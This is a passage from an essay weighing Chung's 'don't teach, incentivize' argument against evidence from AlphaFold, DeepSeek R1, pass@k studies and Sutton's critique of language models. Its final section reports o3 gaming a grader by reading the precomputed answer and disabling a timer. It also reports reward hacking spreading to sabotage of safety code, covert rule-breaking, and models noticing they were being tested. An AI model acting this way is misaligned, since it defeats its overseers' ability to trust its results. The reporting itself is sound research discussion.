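A well-known case of researchers removing structure comes from protein science. AlphaFold 2, which Jumper, Evans and colleagues described in 2021, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. Rotating a protein doesn't change its shape, and Google DeepMind built this fact into the part of the network that places the atoms. If the protein rotates, the prediction rotates with it, a property called equivariance.

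AlphaFold 3, which Abramson, Adler and colleagues described in 2024, dropped the built-in rotational symmetry. It starts with randomly placed atoms and gradually moves them into position. Its network learns to handle rotation from training examples that the developers rotate at random. AlphaFold 3 was more accurate on many tasks, so the built-in symmetry had not been essential.

Chung's advice fits this case, but more compute wasn't the only reason for the change. AlphaFold 2 describes a protein by its amino acids, while AlphaFold 3 also had to handle DNA, RNA and small drug-like molecules, for which that description is clumsy. The task had become broader, as it did when language models moved from translation to general use. AlphaFold 3 also kept other structure, including a component for processing triangles of distances. It sometimes produces molecules with the wrong handedness.

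The developers still used what they knew about rotation, but they moved it from the network into the training data, which is roughly what Brooks said happens to human ingenuity. They could do this because the symmetry is exact, so a computer can make as many correct rotated examples as anyone wants.

Most knowledge can't be turned into data like this. Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher, argued in his 2019 reply to Sutton, *Do We Still Need Models or Just More Data and Compute?*, that human assumptions have to fill the gap where data is scarce. Some evidence from vision supports this. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) measures how closely the activity inside image networks matches that in primate brains. Convolutional networks match fairly well even before training, and networks with weaker built-in assumptions need more data to catch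 up.

Chung's chart has only compute on its horizontal axis, although he also mentions data when he talks about the best amount of structure. If compute grows tenfold but the data doesn't grow, the best amount of structure may hardly change. For example, medical researchers with scans from only a few hundred patients would still need the assumptions built into their models if cheaper chips gave them more compute.

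### Deciding what counts as structure

Chung's theory can easily become true by definition, because someone can always say that a complicated design had too much structure if it lost and the right amount for the time if it won. To avoid this, researchers have to say which design has more structure before they know which one wins.

Even in Chung's main example, which compares encoder-decoder and decoder-only models, it is hard to tell which model has more structure. He objects to structure because it limits a model's freedom. But the decoder-only model is less free in two ways, because its input and output must share parameters and its one-way attention removes almost half of the possible connections between tokens. Chung instead counts assumptions about the task, such as the encoder-decoder's assumption that inputs and outputs differ. Both definitions are reasonable, but his makes the encoder-decoder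 the more structured model.

A fairer test is to fit the curves on small models and predict a crossing before anyone sees it. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to models that handle both images and text. It compares models that use a separate, pretrained network to process images, as most do, with models that learn to process images from scratch.

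At the largest budget in the fit, the models without the separate network needed about 1.6 times as much compute to reach the same loss on image tasks. But their loss fell faster as compute increased, and the fitted curves cross at about 6 × 10²¹ operations, with an 80% interval from 4 × 10²¹ to 10²². Recent flagship models use roughly a thousand times that much, so a large lab could easily test the prediction. The predicted crossing requires much more compute for captioning pictures than for answering science questions, which depend less on accurate visual perception.

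Chen and colleagues also found that two-way attention between parts of an image becomes more useful as compute grows, although the effect is still only about 1%. If structure means anything that limits the model's freedom, both results support Chung, because dropping the separate network and allowing two-way attention both give the model more freedom. But by that definition, the one-way attention in his favourite architecture is also structure that researchers should be trying to remove.

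## Training by incentive instead of instruction

In his MIT talk, "Don't teach. Incentivize.", Chung extends his case against structure from model design to training. A worked solution for a model to copy is also a kind of structure, because it builds in one person's way of solving the problem. Chung argues that a general AI system needs more skills than anyone could list, so the only feasible approach is to reward an outcome and let the model find the skills that produce it. He calls such a training objective an incentive.

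Chung adapts the proverb about teaching a man to fish. He would give the man a taste for fish and make him hungry. The man would then work out how to fish, and along the way he would learn patience and something about the weather, which are useful for other things. Chung accepts that this is slower than a fishing lesson and that the delay is a problem for people, but more compute can shorten it for machines.

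### Why many tasks should favour general skills

Chung's main example of an incentive is next-token prediction. He calls it a weak one because it rewards a model only for predicting the next token well, with no explicit reward for grammar or reasoning. But it applies across an enormous range of text. Jason Wei, who shared the Stanford session with Chung, gave examples of what a good prediction can require. A model needs geography to give "Baku" a higher probability than "London" after "the capital of Azerbaijan is". To finish a film review, it has to judge whether the reviewer liked the film, and to complete an exam's answer key, it may need arithmetic.

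Chung thinks general skills are the cheapest way to do well on so many tasks at once. A toy calculation shows the logic. Suppose a separate trick costs *c* to learn for each task, while a general skill costs *G* to learn once and then *g* for each task it is applied to. The general skill is cheaper when the number of tasks exceeds

G / (c − g)

If *G* is a million, *c* is 10 and *g* is 1, that happens at about 111,000 tasks. The tricks take far less effort for ten tasks but are impractical for trillions.

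This works only if the tasks share a skill and training can find it. Making models bigger also makes tricks easier to learn. In Wei's account, a large model has room to memorise rare facts that a small one would have to leave out. He also thinks large models can do more complicated calculations, so it isn't obvious whether scale favours memory or skill overall.

Models trained this way keep some habits that a general skill would have replaced. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) gives the example of Python code that must count list positions from 1 instead of the usual 0. Many models asked for this write ordinary Python anyway, even though they have seen other languages that count from 1. The paper proposes teaching models to reason by reinforcement learning from the start, which would be a much stronger incentive than the one in Chung's example.

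Chung's answer to failures like this is that researchers should read "it does not work" as "it does not work yet". In his part of the Stanford session, Wei looked at how accuracy changed with scale on 202 language tasks. On 33% of them, small models scored about zero and larger ones suddenly began to succeed, so anyone who had written those tasks off would have been wrong. On another 22%, accuracy stayed flat at every scale he had. When an audience member asked whether the loss had shown any earlier sign of the sudden gains, Wei said he hadn't noticed any. Chung's advice is therefore a good reason to rerun a failed experiment when a better model comes out, but not to expect it to succeed.

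### Copying a solution or earning a reward

Suppose a model has to count the positive whole numbers below 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. A teacher might write that there are 33 multiples of 3 and 19 multiples of 5, that 6 numbers are multiples of both, and that the answer is 33 + 19 − 6 = 46. Training by instruction makes this text more probable, word by word. The model gets no credit for listing the numbers and counting them, although that method also gives 46.

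Training by incentive needs only the number 46. The model writes, say, sixteen attempts of its own, and each gets a reward of 1 if it ends in 46 and 0 if it doesn't. If four succeed, the average reward is 0.25. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and the failures less likely, with a weight of −0.25. Writing ∇ log p(y) for the change to the model's parameters that makes a text *y* more probable, the two updates are:

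- instruction: ∇ log p(y*), where y* is the teacher's solution
- incentive: the average of (r − r̄) ∇ log p(y) over the model's own attempts, where r is an attempt's reward and r̄ is the average reward

Training by instruction and training by incentive make the same kind of adjustment to a model, but on different text. With an incentive, the model can also learn from its mistakes. A 2024 paper by Amrith Setlur and colleagues, covered in Stanford's course slides *RL for Reasoning*, found that using a model's incorrect solutions as well as its correct ones made training on maths eight times as efficient.

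This method has two drawbacks. If all sixteen attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing, so it must be able to solve the problem occasionally before training starts. And an attempt that reaches 46 through bad reasoning is rewarded as much as one that reasons correctly.

The formulas also complicate Chung's terminology, because next-token prediction follows the first one. Training on internet text and training on a teacher's solutions use exactly the same calculation. Chung can still call training on internet text an incentive, since nobody chose the text to demonstrate particular skills and the model has to discover them. But then teaching and incentivising differ only in degree, depending on how much the training text specifies, and "don't teach" is hard to follow literally.

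### What happened when DeepSeek left out the examples

The clearest test came from the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. Its researchers took a large model that had only been pre-trained and trained it on problems with checkable answers, mostly in maths and programming. They rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the requested places, but gave it no worked solutions. They called the resulting model R1-Zero.

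The model's average score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition with 30 problems across two papers, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. The model's reasoning also grew much longer, and it began to review and correct its own steps, which nobody had shown it how to do. This is very close to what one would expect from Chung's talk.

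But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. So for the released model, R1, DeepSeek began with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and added a reward for sticking to one language. That reward slightly lowered the model's performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people preferred the result. DeepSeek later trained the model on about 600,000 reasoning examples, generated by an earlier version of it, and 200,000 examples of other kinds. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME.

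This was a reasonable use of teaching, because rewarding correct answers does not train a model to write readably, and a few thousand examples could do so with little effort.

DeepSeek's experiment with a smaller model fits the slogan less well. Large-scale reinforcement learning brought a 32-billion-parameter model to 47.0% on the AIME. Training the same model to copy solutions written by R1 brought it to 72.6%, with much less compute. For anyone without a giant model, instruction was clearly the better method. Chung could reply that R1 found those solutions through an incentive, and that he advises using as much structure as the available compute requires. Both points are fair, but they make the advice much more useful to the laboratory that trains the largest model than to everyone else.

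"No worked solutions" also applies only to the last stage of training. Earlier training data included a large part of the internet, which is full of worked solutions, and DeepSeek later acknowledged that some of those web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

### New reasoning or easier access to old reasoning

If a model needs occasional successes to learn from, perhaps reinforcement learning only makes it do reliably what it could already do sometimes. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They used a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

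pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a pass@1 of 2% but a pass@256 of over 99%. Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves a problem, while pass@k for a large *k* is meant to show whether it can solve the problem at all.

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning, in maths, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models were better at pass@1, but the original models caught up as *k*, the number of attempts, grew and usually overtook them. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model was about nine points better before training than after it at *k* = 128. On the 30 AIME problems, with 1,024 attempts at each, both versions of a 7-billion-parameter model solved the same 19. The original solved four more, and the trained version solved none that the original had missed. Training seemed to have narrowed the range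 of approaches the model tried.

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, which weakens this result, because random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to some of the hardest problems and found at least one sound solution to most of these problems. But in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if its answer was right and another model judged its reasoning to be correct. By that measure, the trained model scored higher at every *k* they tried on the AIME.

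Other researchers looked for problems that the original model never solves. In *ProRL* (2025), a group at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for over 2,000 steps, much longer than usual, and reported success on some puzzles where the original failed however many attempts it had. Sun and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, found families of programming problems with the same property. After a long period of almost no reward, their model's accuracy suddenly rose to nearly 100%, which is strong evidence for "not yet". But to get the model through that period, they first had to give credit for partly correct programs, so a person had designed some of the steps towards the solution.

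*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), a controlled study by Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue, probably explains much of the disagreement. They trained models from scratch on artificial tasks, so they knew exactly what was in each model's training data. Reinforcement learning extended what a model could do, measured by pass@128, when the tasks were just beyond its ability, but not when they were already easy or far out of reach.

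The difference between new reasoning and more reliable reasoning also matters less than it seems. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time is capable of every step, but it completes the whole proof only about once in 38,000 attempts. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds in more than a third of its attempts, which is often enough to be useful to a mathematician.

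AI researchers also disagree about whether the gains carry over to tasks with no checkable answer. In Latent Space's *[State of RL/Reasoning] IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer* (2025), the former OpenAI researcher Ashvin Nair says that reinforcement learning doesn't generalise beyond what it was trained on. Noam Brown disagrees in *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* and points to Deep Research, whose reports have no single right answer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives the reply closest to Chung's in *We are near the end of the exponential*. He recalls that language models began to generalise only when developers trained them on the whole range of text on the internet, and he expects the same to happen as reinforcement learning spreads from maths contests to code and then to many other tasks. If he's right, the failure to generalise that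 Nair describes is due to rewards that are still too narrow.

### Sutton against language models

Chung built his advice on Sutton's essay, but Sutton doesn't accept next-token prediction as an example of it. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (2025), he calls large language models a dead end. He argues that they learn to imitate what people write, and that predicting the next token isn't a real goal because it changes nothing in the world. Without a goal, a model can't tell whether one action is better than another. He also objects that a language model stops learning when its training ends. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says people shouldn't need the term "continual learning" because all learning is continual.

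Sutton says that language models use a great deal of compute but also depend on human knowledge, through the text they are trained on. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to outperform them, which would make language models another example of the bitter lesson instead of its greatest success.

Chung's best reply is that reasoning models no longer only imitate. R1-Zero learned from its own attempts, with rewards for right answers. Imitation gave it a starting point from which some attempts would succeed, and without any successes there would have been nothing to reward. The results also improve with compute, which meets the standard in Sutton's essay. Brown reports in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* that o1, the reasoning model Chung worked on, performed consistently better with more compute for reinforcement learning.

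That answers the complaint about goals fairly well, at least during training, but not the one about continual learning. R1-Zero's parameters stopped changing when DeepSeek finished training it, and a user who corrects its mistake today will have to correct it again in a new conversation. In a sense, Sutton takes "don't teach, incentivize" more seriously than Chung does, since Sutton would drop the imitation and have the system keep learning from the incentive indefinitely. But no system built that way can yet do what language models do.

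### Where incentives go wrong

A model trained with an incentive may earn the reward in a way its designers didn't intend, which is called reward hacking. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3, a successor to o1, cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (about 30%) at a set of AI research tasks. In one task, which was to make a program faster, o3 searched the computer's memory for the answer that the grading software had already calculated, returned that answer, and disabled the timer. When METR asked o3 whether this sort of behaviour was what the user wanted, it answered no in all ten trials.

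So o3 could tell that it was cheating, and being better at understanding people's wishes wouldn't have helped. On a second, broader set of tasks, its cheating rate was only 0.7%. METR suggests the difference may be partly because the model could see the scoring function in the research tasks. DeepSeek had earlier avoided using a neural network to score R1-Zero's reasoning during training because the model might learn to exploit the scorer.

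Reward hacking can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks where those cheats would work. The model learned to cheat, and when later asked to help write code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it cheated just as much, but the bad behaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. The reward was the same in both cases, so the short instruction changed what the model learned from it.

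AI companies do teach some behaviour explicitly. One example is *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, which Chung lists among his own papers. The researchers give a model difficult requests along with the relevant written safety rules, and the model reasons about how the rules apply as it answers. They keep the good answers, remove the rules from the prompts, and train the model to reproduce the reasoning and the answers, so that it learns to recall the rules by itself. They then use reinforcement learning, with scores from a second model, which is given the rules.

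The method therefore uses instruction first and an incentive afterwards. In the paper's experiments, leaving out either stage gave worse results than using both. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research applied the method to rules against deceiving users and developers. In their tests, o3's rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, fell from 13% to 0.4%. Some of the improvement may have come from the model detecting more often that it was being tested.

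The safety work is consistent with Chung's argument about skills, but it contradicts the slogan "don't teach", at least if the slogan is read as applying to everything a model should learn. A model can discover how to factor a number because its answer can be checked against the number. It can't discover a company's policy on medical advice this way, because people decided the policy and somebody has to tell the model what it is. Rules are also most necessary where the reward can't take into account what the model did to earn it.

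The evidence on how to teach models is fairly favourable to Chung's view. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, May 2026) compared several ways of training older Claude models to behave well. Training directly on situations like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Documents explaining the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did stories about AIs behaving well.

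This is all instruction, but the narrow kind failed as Chung would predict, by teaching the model a trick for one type of case. The broader material gave the model reasons it could apply elsewhere.
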